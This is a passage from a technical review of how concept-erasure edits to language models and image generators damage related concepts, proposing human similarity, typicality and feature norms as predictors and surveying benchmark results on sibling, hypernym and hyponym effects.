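People would judge a castle and a fortress to be similar regardless of how a model's text encoder represents the two words. Psychologists and linguists have collected such judgements for decades and published them as similarity norms. Rinberg and colleagues define semantic distance broadly enough to include these norms, although their examples come from vectors, databases and search rankings. But no published study appears to have scored an edited language model or image generator against human norms. This section is therefore a proposal based on existing norms and two studies of unedited language models.

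### Similarity and association

Cups are similar to mugs but not to coffee, although the words "cup" and "coffee" often occur together, a relation that psychologists call *association*. Older norms mixed similarity with association. In WordSim-353, a widely used set of 353 word pairs, coffee and cup scored 6.8 out of 10, higher than car and train. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) designed *SimLex-999* to measure similarity alone.

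Of the 999 pairs, 900 came from a free-association study, in which people wrote down the first related word that came to mind for each cue word. The other 99 pairs had no such connection. The set has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs. Five hundred people in the United States rated the pairs online. Their instructions gave frog and toad as an example of very similar things, and car and tyre as things that are only related. Each pair's score, from 0 to 10, is the average of ratings from at least 36 people. When another 100 people rated the WordSim-353 pairs under these instructions, the average score fell from 5.91 to 4.07.

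These norms suggest a simple test. If spillover follows similarity, removing "car" from a model should harm "bike" more than "petrol". If it follows association, "petrol" should suffer at least as much. Cup and mug would make a worse test, because they are so close in meaning that an edit to one arguably should affect the other. SimLex-999 also gives an association score for each pair, so a tester could estimate both effects at once:

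drop = a + b × similarity + c × association

The drop is how much the model's score on one word of a pair falls after an edit removes the other. If both ratings are on the same scale, a large b and a small c would mean that the drop mostly tracks similarity.

The most informative pairs are those with one high rating and one low. "Attention" and "awareness" have a similarity of 8.73, but people rarely think of one when given the other. "Leave" and "enter" are strongly associated but have a similarity of only 1.38. Similarity ratings may predict spillover poorly for opposites like these, since leaving and entering have a lot in common and an edit that removed one might easily damage the other.

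Association is harder to interpret in image generators. Pictures of coffee usually include a cup, so an edit that removes cups will change those pictures even if the model still draws the coffee well. The tester would have to score only whether the coffee is recognisable.

Hill and colleagues also show that a taxonomy can miss associations between words. Over 10% of the pairs in the whole free-association collection had a Wu–Palmer similarity below 0.25. Refrigerator and food scored 0.235, so a tester who drew controls from distant branches of WordNet could pick "food" as an unrelated control for "refrigerator".

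### Typical and atypical members

*HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2016) asked more than 600 native English speakers, "Is X a type of Y?" They answered with a slider, and at least ten people rated each of the 2,163 noun pairs and 453 verb pairs. WordNet records only that cats and crabs are both animals, but the raters gave "cat" 10.0 as a type of animal and "crab" 7.27. As types of vehicle, "car" scored 10.0 and "bicycle" 8.00.

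In *THINGSplus*, Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart (2023) measured typicality for 1,448 objects in 53 categories. Each person saw a category, such as "animal", with words for eight of its members, and sorted the words by how many people they thought would name each one first. Two random halves of the answers agreed closely, with an average reliability of 0.97.

An edit should affect typical members of a category more than atypical ones, but the implications depend on the target. If the target is "vehicle", the edit is meant to remove every vehicle, so typicality predicts where under-erasure will occur. The edited model is more likely to keep bicycles than cars. If the target is a single member, typicality predicts how much removing it will damage its hypernym. Removing "car" should damage "vehicle" more than removing "bicycle" does.

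Typical members of a category also tend to have common names, so a tester needs to control for word frequency. Stoinski and colleagues let people set aside words they didn't know, which reduces but doesn't remove the effect of familiarity. Asking people which words they would say first probably also favours common words.

HyperLex scores can't replace a distance measure. Mouse and rat score 7.78 for similarity in SimLex-999 but only 2.22 in HyperLex, because a mouse isn't a type of rat. HyperLex scores also rise with taxonomic distance. Nouns average 7.99 when they are one link below their category in WordNet and 8.62 when they are four or more links below it. Vulić and colleagues suggest that membership is easier to judge when the category is much broader than the member. Path similarity would fall over the same range, so using HyperLex as a distance measure would reverse the order. The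 scores are more useful for comparing members of one category.

### Shared features

Feature norms record what people say when asked to describe a concept. The best known are the McRae norms, which cover 541 objects. *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* (2026) reports that 725 people contributed to the McRae norms, with 30 describing each object. The McRae norms include a feature only if at least five of those 30 people listed it.

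*The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) describes a newer set collected from 123 speakers of British English. It covers 638 concepts, again with 30 people for each. Everyone had to give at least five features per concept, and the set keeps any feature that at least two people listed. For "turtle", 23 people mentioned a shell and seven said turtles are slow.

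The number of people who listed each feature gives every concept a vector. The similarity of two concepts is then the cosine of their vectors:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

In the example below, the turtle counts come from Devereux and colleagues' partly processed list, and the snail and crocodile counts are invented.

| Feature | Turtle | Snail | Crocodile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a shell | 23 | 26 | 0 |
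| Swims | 18 | 0 | 16 |
| Is green | 8 | 1 | 18 |
| Is slow | 7 | 24 | 0 |
| Has four legs | 5 | 0 | 9 |

For the turtle and the snail, the top of the fraction is 23 × 26 + 8 × 1 + 7 × 24, or 774. The vectors have lengths of √991 (about 31.5) and √1,253 (about 35.4), so the cosine is 774 / (31.5 × 35.4), or 0.69. The same calculation gives 0.59 for the turtle and the crocodile.

Based on these five features, removing "turtle" should harm "snail" more than "crocodile". A taxonomy predicts the opposite, because turtles and crocodiles are reptiles and snails are molluscs. A full feature list might reverse the order, but a tester should look for disagreements like this one, because human norms could add information there that a taxonomy lacks. Devereux and colleagues leave out category labels such as "is a reptile" when they calculate similarity, which makes their measure more independent of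 a taxonomy.

Feature norms can also be used to predict spillover for individual facts. If damage follows shared features, a language model that has lost "turtle" should do worse on questions about a snail's shell than on questions about its slime. A single distance between "turtle" and "snail" can't be used to predict that difference.

The choice of norms matters, however. Devereux and colleagues used the CSLB and McRae norms separately to calculate the similarity of every pair among the 415 concepts that appear in both, and the two sets of similarities had a rank correlation of only 0.62. A tester who finds that damage follows similarity in the CSLB norms should therefore check whether it also follows similarity in the McRae norms.

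### The odd one out

Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, showed people photographs of three objects and asked which was least like the other two, instead of asking for ratings. Over 12,000 people made 4.70 million of these choices about 1,854 objects. Two objects count as similar if people tend to keep them together, whatever the third object is.

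The 1,854 objects make 1.06 billion possible trios, far too many to test, so the researchers fitted a model that describes each object by 66 properties, such as how plant-related or how green it is, and estimates the similarity of any pair. It correctly predicted 64% of the choices that weren't used to fit it, compared with 33% for guessing. Disagreement between people limits any model to about 68%.

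THINGS is probably the best of these norms for plotting a damage curve, because it can compare one target with every other object in the set:

| Norms | Coverage | Comparisons available for one target |
|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 666 noun pairs | About 2 |
| HyperLex | 2,163 noun pairs | About 2 |
| THINGSplus typicality | 53 categories | About 44 members per category |
| McRae | 541 concepts | 540 |
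| CSLB | 638 concepts | 637 |
| THINGS odd-one-out | 1,854 objects | 1,853 |

With SimLex-999 or HyperLex, a tester would have to make hundreds of separate edits and pool the results.

THINGS also suits image generators because it uses photographs, so people could judge objects by their appearance as well as their meaning. The 66 properties may also help explain the damage. If an edit to remove "lettuce" harms green objects more than other plants, the model probably shares colour information between lettuce and those green objects.

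### Property sentences before and after an edit

Feature norms can also supply test questions for language models. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) turns an extended version of the CSLB norms into *minimal pairs*, sentences that differ only in the concept they mention. One pair is "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". A model passes if it gives "can fly" a higher probability after "A robin" than after "A penguin". Both sentences use the same property phrase, so its rarity doesn't favor either one.

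The original norms had too many gaps for this. People had listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals, presumably because it is too obvious to mention, so a model that attributed breathing to the other 146 would have been marked wrong. Researchers filled the gaps by hand for 521 concepts and 3,645 properties, which gave 49,280 pairs.

Misra and colleagues chose the false concepts in four ways. For the fact that zebras have stripes, they chose the horse as the zebra's nearest neighbour in WordNet, the deer as the nearest by shared features, the giraffe as the nearest by word co-occurrence, and the bat at random. Across 22 language models, the best score on any of the three kinds of similar pair was 76%, while the lowest score on random pairs was 71%. These models are now several years old, but the comparison still matters for testing edits because a preservation set made of random pairs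 could miss damage that makes a model confuse zebras with horses.

The second part of COMPS tests inherited properties with made-up words, as in "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." The model can't have memorised whether wugs can fly, so it has to use information about robins. A harder version adds a distracting sentence about a penguin. Chance accuracy is 50%. Average accuracy was 68.9% without the distraction, 59.2% with it at the start, and 47.2% with it just before the conclusion.

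To use these pairs on an edited model, a tester would first discard any that the base model fails, along with any that mention the target. For each remaining pair, the tester would calculate a margin before and after the edit:

m = log p("can fly" | "A robin") − log p("can fly" | "A penguin")

In an invented example, removing "parrot" cuts this margin from 2.0 to 0.5. In the base model, "can fly" was 7.4 times as likely after "A robin" as after "A penguin", but in the edited model it is only 1.6 times as likely. The edited model still passes, so a pass rate would miss the damage. The tester should also report the two probabilities separately, because the margin would rise if the edit harmed only the model's knowledge of penguins.

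The sentences about wugs could reveal two further problems. If the target is "robin" and the edited model no longer prefers "A robin can fly" but still passes the wug version, the edit may have under-erased the knowledge, leaving it in a less direct form. If the target is "parrot" and the model fails only the wug version for robins, the edit has damaged an inference that direct questions don't test.

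Both results need a comparison with the base model. The unedited models that Misra and colleagues tested passed the wug version for 41.3% of the pairs they had failed in the direct version. Passing only the wug version is therefore weak evidence of under-erasure unless it becomes much more common after the edit.

### What language models treat as related

Human similarity can help predict a language model's behavior only if the model uses something like it. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested this on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They told each model that a category had an invented property, then asked whether something else had it too. For example, if dogs are "daxable", are corgis daxable? Half the questions were about members of the category and half were about other things.

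The models mostly followed the taxonomy, answering yes for members and no for non-members 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. But the probability of a yes also rose with similarity. Its rank correlation with similarity scores from an earlier version of the THINGS model was 0.59 to 0.68. Part of this correlation arises because members are usually more similar to their category than non-members are, but similarity also made a difference within each group. Llama 3 even leaned towards yes for non-members that closely resembled the category.

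The researchers then looked for the part of each model's activations that controlled the answer. They copied it from one question to another and checked whether the answer changed as the taxonomy required. On a balanced set of questions, this worked 80% to 85% of the time at the best location in each model. On a harder set of dissimilar members and similar non-members, it worked only 63% to 67% of the time. When they measured similarity with vectors for word senses instead, the success rate fell by only three to five points. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are entangled inside the models.

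If so, an edit that removes "bird" could also affect things that merely resemble birds. In the THINGS scores, the bee (0.92) is closer to "bird" than the penguin is (0.82). A WordNet list of birds would include the penguin, which the edit should remove, but not the bee, which it should keep. The bee is therefore a good candidate for a preservation set, although nobody has yet shown that removing "bird" harms it. The study changed activations while the models answered questions about invented properties, which is quite different from removing a concept.

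The results also make tests such as TAXI harder to interpret. TAXI checks whether a model edited to classify a cobra as a dog also gives the cobra a dog's properties. If the model transfers only some of them, the edit may not be the only cause, because even an unedited model is less likely to extend a property to an unusual member of a category.

### What the norms leave out

Existing norms mostly cover common English nouns. SimLex-999 and HyperLex exclude phrases of more than one word and proper names, which rules out "Clumber spaniel" and "Pikachu". THINGS omits "robin" because people looking at the pictures just called it a bird. Devereux and colleagues left out "cougar" and "chickadee" because few Britons know them. Feature norms in other languages, including Dutch, Italian and Chinese, also tend to cover everyday concepts.

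The norms therefore omit most of what developers want to remove. Researchers could use them to test whether damage generally follows human similarity, with ordinary nouns as targets, but not to find the neighbours of Stephen King. The norms also contain little information about other senses of a word. The CSLB norms specify one sense where a name is ambiguous, as in "seal (animal)", and SimLex-999 gives each word pair a single rating without context.

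People also disagree with each other, with an average correlation between two raters of 0.67 for SimLex-999 and 0.85 for HyperLex. In the THINGS experiment, people who saw the same trio again soon after made the same choice about 86% of the time, well above the 68% limit set by differences between people. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as similar, not just carelessness. An average rating hides this disagreement, so small differences between two neighbours' scores shouldn't carry much weight.

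Where no norms exist, testers could collect their own. The 25 concepts that Bui and colleagues tested after removing the English springer make 300 pairs. HyperLex's raters took about ten minutes to rate 79 pairs, so ten ratings of every pair would take a little over six hours of raters' time. Most people couldn't compare a Clumber with a Blenheim spaniel from the names alone, so they would need photographs. Ratings of photographs would suit a test of an image generator, but testing a language model would also require raters who know the breeds.

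## Effects on co-hyponyms

Researchers seem to have measured damage to siblings in more detail than damage to any other relatives, mostly in image generators. For language models, the best evidence is Mahan and colleagues' finding that answers about a target's siblings got worse unless the retain set covered those siblings. The edit that removed the English springer from Stable Diffusion was part of a larger experiment that also targeted other concepts.

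### The NetFive experiment

Bui and colleagues' test set, NetFive, has five groups of five categories from ImageNet, a large photo collection that takes its categories from WordNet. For each group, they used Stable Diffusion to generate 500 pictures of one concept, the anchor. They then ran a classifier on the pictures and chose four neighbours from the labels that appeared most often among its top ten predictions. The table shows how many of the 500 pictures got each label.

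| Anchor | Neighbours |
|---|---|
| English springer | Clumber spaniel (315), English setter (160), Blenheim spaniel (45), Border collie (39) |
| Garbage truck | Moving van (244), fire engine (188), ambulance (97), school bus (33) |
| French horn | Bassoon (327), trombone (210), oboe (199), saxophone (38) |
| Church | Monastery (445), bell cote (274), dome (134), library (17) |
| Cassette player | Polaroid camera (78), loudspeaker (51), typewriter keyboard (19), projector (9) |

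They then removed one concept at a time by mapping its name to an empty prompt. After each edit, they ran the same top-five test on 500 pictures of each concept and recorded how far each concept's detection rate had fallen.

The large drops were mostly within the target's own group. Removing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity, which have little in common with anything in NetFive, did little harm to most of the 25 concepts. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which had different training data, showed the same pattern. Damage outside the target's group was weak and showed up mainly in more sensitive measures, such as the classifier's confidence in its labels.

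Removing one concept could harm a second much more than removing the second harmed the first. Path similarity and Wu–Palmer similarity are the same in both directions, so neither could predict this asymmetry.

A third finding, that every edit harmed concepts the model already drew poorly, may explain some of the asymmetry. The base model drew a recognisable oboe or bell cote only about 60% to 80% of the time, and one of its failed oboes was a picture of a man. Both concepts got worse whatever the target was. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile concepts were the bell cote and the projector. When only the classifier's top label counted, the oboe's score fell by more than 30 points after every edit. Chance would move a 60% score by only about three points between batches of 500 pictures, so it doesn't explain the drops. If removing the French horn harms the oboe more than removing the oboe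 harms the French horn, the oboe's fragility could be the whole reason. A tester who chose rare siblings and common controls would see the same effect and might attribute it to the sibling relation.

NetFive's groups are small and hand-picked, with only four neighbours for each anchor. They aren't strictly groups of siblings. A dome is part of a building, and WordNet doesn't put the Border collie near the spaniels. Bui and colleagues picked neighbours that the classifier already confused with the anchor, which made local damage more likely to appear. The set has few concepts at a moderate distance, such as a cat for the dog group, so it can't show how quickly the damage fades with distance.

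### What the target turns into

An edit must give the model something to draw in place of the target. In a second experiment, Bui and colleagues repeated the edits with seven replacements for each target: a synonym, two closely related concepts, a hypernym, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt.

Mapping the target to a synonym did the least damage but was also the least effective at removing the target. Mapping it to an unrelated concept did about as much damage as mapping it to the empty prompt. A hypernym was a poor compromise because turning "English springer" into "dog" still damaged the other dogs. In three of the groups, a hypernym also removed the target slightly less completely. The best replacement in all five groups was a close relative, such as the Clumber spaniel for the English springer or the moving van for the garbage truck.

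Bui and colleagues' explanation is that turning one thing into a similar thing takes a smaller change to the weights. The formula for TIME shows why this would help, because the disturbance to any neighbour is proportional to Wr − Wc, the difference between the signals for the replacement and the target. Using a sibling as the replacement makes that difference small, so everything else changes less, but a synonym makes it so small that the target barely changes either. Bui and colleagues' method uses training instead of a formula, but the same reasoning probably applies.

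The sibling result may look slightly better than it should. The training objective has a second term that keeps the model's output for the replacement steady. If that term was active here, mapping the springer to the Clumber directly protected one of the four neighbours in the test. A sibling is also not always an acceptable substitute. Few people who asked for a springer would mind getting a Clumber, but a company that wanted Mickey Mouse removed would not accept Minnie Mouse as the replacement.

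Bui and colleagues built a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE) that searches a list during training for a good replacement for the removed concept. How well it works depends on the list. In one test, they removed five of the ten everyday object classes and checked the other five. With a list of lookalikes from ChatGPT, the model still drew the preserved classes 96% of the time, but the removed ones were recognisable in 58% of pictures. With ImageNet's categories as the list, the figures were 94% and 7%. For "church", AGE had picked words like "chapel" and "shrine" from the ChatGPT list, which are too close to the target.

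Their largest test removed all 25 NetFive concepts at once and checked 75 others. Of these, 25 were similar to the removed concepts, such as the Chihuahua and the red fox, which are similar to the removed dogs. The other 50 were unrelated. The table gives the average share of pictures that the classifier recognised.

| Concepts | Base model | ESD | AGE, hand-made list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 96.7% | 21.7% | 31.4% |
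| Similar | 97.6% | 61.2% | 91.1% |
| Unrelated | 96.3% | 77.5% | 92.1% |

With ESD, similar concepts lost about twice as much as unrelated ones on average, but losses varied widely between groups. Relatives of the removed dogs fell only from 100% to 94%, while those of the removed electronic devices fell from 92% to 22%. Some unrelated groups lost over 30 points. Damage from 25 removals is therefore much less local than damage from one. UCE left almost nothing recognisable in this test. AGE protected the neighbours much better than ESD, but it also removed the targets less thoroughly. Its hand-made list consisted of broad words such as "dog" and "instrument", so this result doesn't add to the evidence for using siblings as replacements.

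### Removing a single breed

In *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025) tested much closer relatives. They removed three dog breeds, three flowers and three birds from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. They also introduced FADE, an erasure method meant to protect the target's *concept neighbourhood*.

To find this neighbourhood, they have the base model draw every concept in a dataset and convert each picture into a vector with an image encoder. They average the vectors for each concept and take the five concepts whose averages have the highest cosine similarity to the target's. They present this as a substitute for a taxonomy such as WordNet where none is available, but the two methods can give different neighbours. The Welsh springer's only sibling in WordNet is the English springer, but its nearest neighbour in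 pictures is the Brittany spaniel. The saluki, a slender, greyhound-like hunting dog, is eighth, while the Clumber spaniel isn't among the ten nearest.

The next table shows how often a classifier recognised each breed before and after edits to remove the Welsh springer. Concept Ablation (CA) maps the target to a broader concept, here "dog", and SPM adds small removable modules to the model.

| Breed | Similarity to target | Base model | ESD | CA | SPM | FADE |
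|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh springer (target) | – | 99% | 0% | 37% | 42% | 0% |
| Brittany spaniel | 98.2 | 95% | 0% | 58% | 55% | 82% |
| English springer | 97.1 | 90% | 0% | 51% | 24% | 90% |
| English setter | 95.1 | 94% | 0% | 57% | 74% | 93% |
| Cocker spaniel | 95.1 | 99% | 40% | 82% | 84% | 99% |
| Sussex spaniel | 93.6 | 100% | 61% | 85% | 89% | 100% |

ESD removed the target along with its three closest neighbours. Its scores are mostly multiples of ten, which suggests that they come from very few pictures, but the effect is large enough to leave little doubt that ESD damaged the neighbours. CA and SPM spared more of the neighbours, partly because they left much of the target in place. Receler, which is not in the table, was the most destructive of the well-known methods. It removed all nine targets completely and left their neighbours recognisable in 0.1% to 6% of pictures,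 depending on the target. FADE kept the neighbours recognisable in 90% to 97% of pictures.

FADE had an advantage, because its training protects the same five neighbours that the test measures. Thakral and colleagues therefore also tested the next 95 nearest concepts, which the training had not covered, and accuracy stayed above 75%. When they plotted accuracy against similarity for several methods, ESD's accuracy dropped sharply for neighbours above about 78% similarity, Receler's above 80% and SPM's above 90%.

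Visual similarity doesn't fully explain these results. SPM damaged the English springer far more than the Brittany spaniel, although the Brittany looks more like the target. The English springer shares the word "springer" with the target. When SPM removed the blue jay, the blue-winged warbler lost 29 points, while the cardinal, which is about as visually similar to the blue jay, lost only 4. Siblings often share part of their names, so a test of siblings is partly a test of shared words. Including some siblings with unrelated names, such as the Clumber, would help separate the effect of shared words from that of visual similarity.

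Removing a concept sometimes causes the model to generate something quite different when prompted for a sibling. After ESD or Receler removed the blanket flower, a prompt for a "Black-eyed Susan flower" produced an image of a girl with a black eye, and "Sweet William flower" produced an image of a man.

Thakral and colleagues also tried a sibling as the replacement, and their result doesn't fit well with NetFive's. When they used CA to map the Welsh springer to the English springer instead of to "dog", the average score for the neighbours fell from 66.7% to 61.4%. The sibling edit also removed more of the target, about 80% by their combined score, compared with 63% for the "dog" edit. Because the edits differ in strength as well as in replacement, we can't tell from this comparison which replacement is better. A fair test would compare the damage to neighbours with the settings adjusted so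 that both edits remove the same share of the target.

### The German Shepherd comparison

In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared FADE with CePU, a new method designed for generators that need only a few steps to make a picture. They removed the German Shepherd from one such generator, DreamShaper-V8-LCM, and tested the five neighbours that Thakral and colleagues had identified, with 500 pictures of each.

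| Breed | Base model | FADE | CePU |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Shepherd (target) | 98.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Malinois | 35.2% | 22.4% | 35.0% |
| Rottweiler | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Norwegian elkhound | 61.8% | 58.2% | 57.8% |
| Labrador retriever | 98.2% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Golden retriever | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Average of the five neighbours | 79.04% | 75.28% | 77.76% |

Both methods preserved these neighbours well. In Thakral and colleagues' test of the same target, ESD left them at an average of 20%. CePU's lead over FADE comes entirely from the Malinois, a Belgian shepherd dog that looks very similar to a German Shepherd. Without it, the averages are 88.5% for FADE and 88.45% for CePU. The 12.6-point difference on the Malinois is too large to be chance variation between pictures, but the base model usually failed to draw this breed recognisably. A filter that required eight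 recognisable pictures out of ten would have excluded both the Malinois and the elkhound.

CePU changed the neighbours' pictures less than FADE did, scoring 0.057 against 0.079 on LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look. CePU's training used the other breeds as examples to preserve, so its scores also reflect this direct protection.

### Goldfish, cats and painters

Dog breeds are an unusually hard case. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) used more ordinary concepts in *EraseBench*, a benchmark with over 100 concepts and more than 1,000 prompts. They tested five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion. For each target, they measured related concepts with at least ten prompts and ten pictures per prompt, and classified the pictures with CLIP.

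One of the paper's four sets contains visually similar objects, such as "tiger", "cheetah", "lynx" and "panther" for the target "cat". A second contains artists with similar styles, and a third contains things that people often mention together. The paper describes the fourth as a test of subsets and supersets, but its examples are mostly co-hyponyms, such as guppies and koi for the target "goldfish". The table shows average accuracy on the related concepts. The AdvUnlearn method trains against prompts designed to bring the target back.

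| Set | Example | Base | UCE | MACE | ESD | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | cat, tiger | 85.0% | 82.7% | 66.4% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| "Subset–superset" | goldfish, koi | 92.1% | 87.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% | 60.1% | 36.7% |
| Artists | Degas, Cassatt | 69.1% | 61.0% | 49.2% | 40.3% | 27.4% | 22.8% |
| Common pairs | sun, moon | 88.5% | 86.1% | 70.7% | 70.6% | 64.6% | 57.5% |

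Every method damaged co-hyponyms, such as the goldfish's siblings, more than it damaged the visually similar objects. UCE did the least damage by far, but it left the target recognisable in 42% of pictures in the first set, compared with 8% to 25% for the other methods.

The common pairs degraded about as much as the similar objects, or more. This might mean that association matters as much as similarity, although the sun and the moon are arguably co-hyponyms too. Amara and colleagues didn't include a set of unrelated concepts, so their results can't show whether related concepts degrade more than others. They also removed any concept that the base model consistently drew badly, which makes the drops easier to interpret but excludes the fragile concepts that lost the most in NetFive.

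### Siblings that the base model already confuses

All these tests assume that the base model and the classifier can tell siblings apart, which isn't always true. *DiffusionPID* (Zawar, Dewan and colleagues, 2024) used WordNet to find 798 pairs of co-hyponyms and put both words of each pair into a prompt for unedited Stable Diffusion 2.1. In the paper's examples, the model drew only one of the two things, or a mixture of both. It confused "chair" with "sofa" and "barrier" with "railing".

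Zawar and colleagues explain these failures with a measure of *redundancy*, the information about each part of the picture that both words supply. Redundancy was high exactly where the single or mixed object appeared, which suggests that the model treated the two words as nearly the same. They illustrate this with selected pictures and don't report how often the confusion occurs. A prompt with two siblings is also harder than the prompts in most tests of edits, which name one thing at a time.

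The classifiers themselves also confuse co-hyponyms. When Bui and colleagues prompted the unedited model for a Welsh springer spaniel, the classifier ranked "English springer" first for only 2.5% of the pictures but in the top five for 72.5%. The top-five rule therefore often counts one breed as another. But using only the top label can be much too strict. It would fail 95% of the base model's pictures of cassette players, while the top-five rule passes 97%.

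Comparing each sibling's score with the base model's partly solves this problem, because it cancels classifier errors that are the same before and after the edit, such as missing one Clumber in ten. It does not cancel errors that change with the edit. Suppose a base model responds to 100 prompts for a Clumber with 70 Clumbers and 30 English springers. The two breeds look so similar that the classifier puts "Clumber" in its top five for every image, giving a score of 100%. An edit then removes the English springer perfectly, and the 30 springers become dogs of no particular breed. The score falls to 70%, although the model still draws all 70 Clumbers. A tester would report 30 points of collateral damage, when the edit had only removed springers that the model should not have drawn.

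The Malinois may be a real case of this. If DreamShaper often draws a German Shepherd when asked for a Malinois, an edit that removes German Shepherds has to change those pictures, and that change may not count as damage. Testers could check whether this happens by recording which breed the classifier assigns to each picture before and after the edit, not just whether the breed is correct.

Thakral and colleagues trained their classifier on the generator's own pictures, which raises the base scores. Their base model scored 99% on the Malinois, compared with 35% for DreamShaper in Patel and colleagues' test. The generators differ, but the classifier may explain part of the gap too. But a classifier trained this way learns what Stable Diffusion draws for "Malinois", whether or not the pictures look like the breed. It may also misclassify an accurate picture of a Malinois from an edited model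 whose style has shifted.

People didn't agree with that classifier either. Thakral and colleagues asked 40 people to judge pictures from the edited models, after showing them real examples of each concept. They judged that FADE had removed the target in only 52% of cases, compared with over 99% according to the classifier. They recognised 70% of the neighbours, compared with at least 90% for the classifier. Some participants may have mistaken one spaniel for another. Having the same people rate the base model's pictures would show how often that happens without an edit.

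## Effects on hypernyms and hyponyms

The main danger for hyponyms is under-erasure, because an edit that removes "dog" should usually remove every breed too. Most of the evidence comes from SEE, a benchmark for image generators by Saha and colleagues.

SEE's objects and categories come from COCO. Each of the 79 objects has 64 prompts, for a total of 5,056. One prompt is the object's name alone, and the other 63 add one of three sizes, one of three colours, one of three materials, or a combination of these, such as "a small red wooden car". Saha and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods (UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn) and generated four pictures per prompt. They used CLIP to identify what the pictures showed and checked the results with three models that answer questions about images.

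### Removing "vehicle" but not cars

In one test, they removed a whole category, such as "vehicle", then prompted the model for members of that category, such as "a car" or "a large truck". CLIP assigned each picture to one of the 11 categories, and the table shows how often it still chose the removed one.

| Removed category | Base model | After removal, range over six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6–95.4% |
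| Furniture | 97.0% | 89.4–97.0% |
| Animal | 92.6% | 89.7–94.8% |
| Outdoor | 91.0% | 88.9–93.3% |
| Food | 94.3% | 87.9–93.8% |
| Appliance | 91.0% | 87.8–91.0% |
| Sports | 88.3% | 81.0–84.8% |
| Electronic | 86.0% | 78.6–81.2% |
| Accessory | 91.7% | 75.4–81.6% |
| Kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9–66.1% |
| Indoor | 86.0% | 57.4–62.2% |

Seven of the 11 categories stayed above 80% with every method. Saha and colleagues write eight in one place and six in another, but the count from their figures is seven. The count is also seven with two of the three question-answering models and six with the third, though those checks cover only four of the methods. Many of the edits made hardly any difference. After the removal of "animal" with UCE, animals were slightly easier to recognise than before.

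"Kitchen" and "indoor" fell furthest, but neither is a hypernym of its members. A fork, for example, isn't a kind of kitchen. Removing "kitchen" might take away the worktop behind the fork, which would make CLIP less likely to choose "kitchen" even if the fork were perfect. Five category names (vehicle, furniture, animal, food and appliance) are true hypernyms of most of their members. In those five, at least 87% of the pictures still showed the removed category, whatever the method. A stricter taxonomy would therefore have made the under-erasure look worse.

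The same methods worked much better when the prompt contained the target's own name. After they removed a single object, such as "car", prompts for it in various sizes, colours and materials, such as "red car", still produced it in 23% to 34% of pictures on average, down from 93%. Removing "vehicle", by contrast, barely affects "car", which suggests that the edits act on a phrase more than on a category.

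Results differ widely between objects, which the averages don't show. After SPM removed "car", 81% of the pictures for car prompts still showed a car, compared with 35% after UCE. Saha and colleagues list the fork, the bed and the toaster as the easiest objects to erase, but the base model drew them recognisably less than 40% of the time even before any edit.

When Saha and colleagues removed "couch" and its 63 variants all at once, the edited models still produced couches. Removing them one after another worked better, although models edited with RECE and MACE still produced couch-like objects. A developer who wanted to remove every vehicle could take the list of narrower concepts from a taxonomy, but each extra edit could also damage something else.

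### Damage outside the target

The edits that left many hyponyms in place also harmed concepts they should have kept. When the target was an object or one of its variants, accuracy on everything else fell from 92% to between 53% (SPM) and 67% (UCE). Concepts close to the target lost more accuracy. Removing "cup" reduced accuracy on cups to between 8% and 10% with the four methods reported, but it also reduced accuracy on wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47%.

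These average losses are much larger than Bui and colleagues' results suggest, since removing a single target left most of the unrelated concepts in their test intact. Prompt wording may explain some of the difference. In one of SEE's examples, removing "red car" makes the model draw a white bus when asked for a red one, so the model can still draw a bus but the picture no longer matches the prompt.

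Saha and colleagues also tested whether the target's attributes move to other objects. After removing "couch", they used prompts such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". The second object took on the first one's attribute in 35% of pictures from the base model and in 52% to 61% of pictures from the edited models.

Editing increased colour leakage more than size leakage. Colour leaked in 20% of the base model's pictures and in 46% to 50% after editing. Size rose from 55% to between 67% and 76% with four methods, so it does leak most after editing, as they report. A tester who checked only whether the plant was still there would miss this damage.

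### Edits that do reach the members

Some methods remove hyponyms much more thoroughly. When Wang and colleagues removed "dog" with STEREO in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, almost nothing remained of neighbours such as "puppy" and "labrador". SAeUron, which acts on activations while the model runs, left those neighbours with a preservation score of 4.3 out of 100. These edits affected more than the word "dog", but the scores don't separate wanted losses from unwanted ones.

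*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents HGSS, a method that changes the encoded prompt each time the model runs and leaves the weights alone. HGSS looks up the prompt's words in WordNet and treats any hyponym of the target concept as something to remove. With mammals as the target, it therefore acts on "a poodle running in the park", although the prompt doesn't contain the word "mammal". One rule ignores links through very general concepts such as "entity", which would connect cars with apples. Another stops the method from treating a baseball bat as a mammal.

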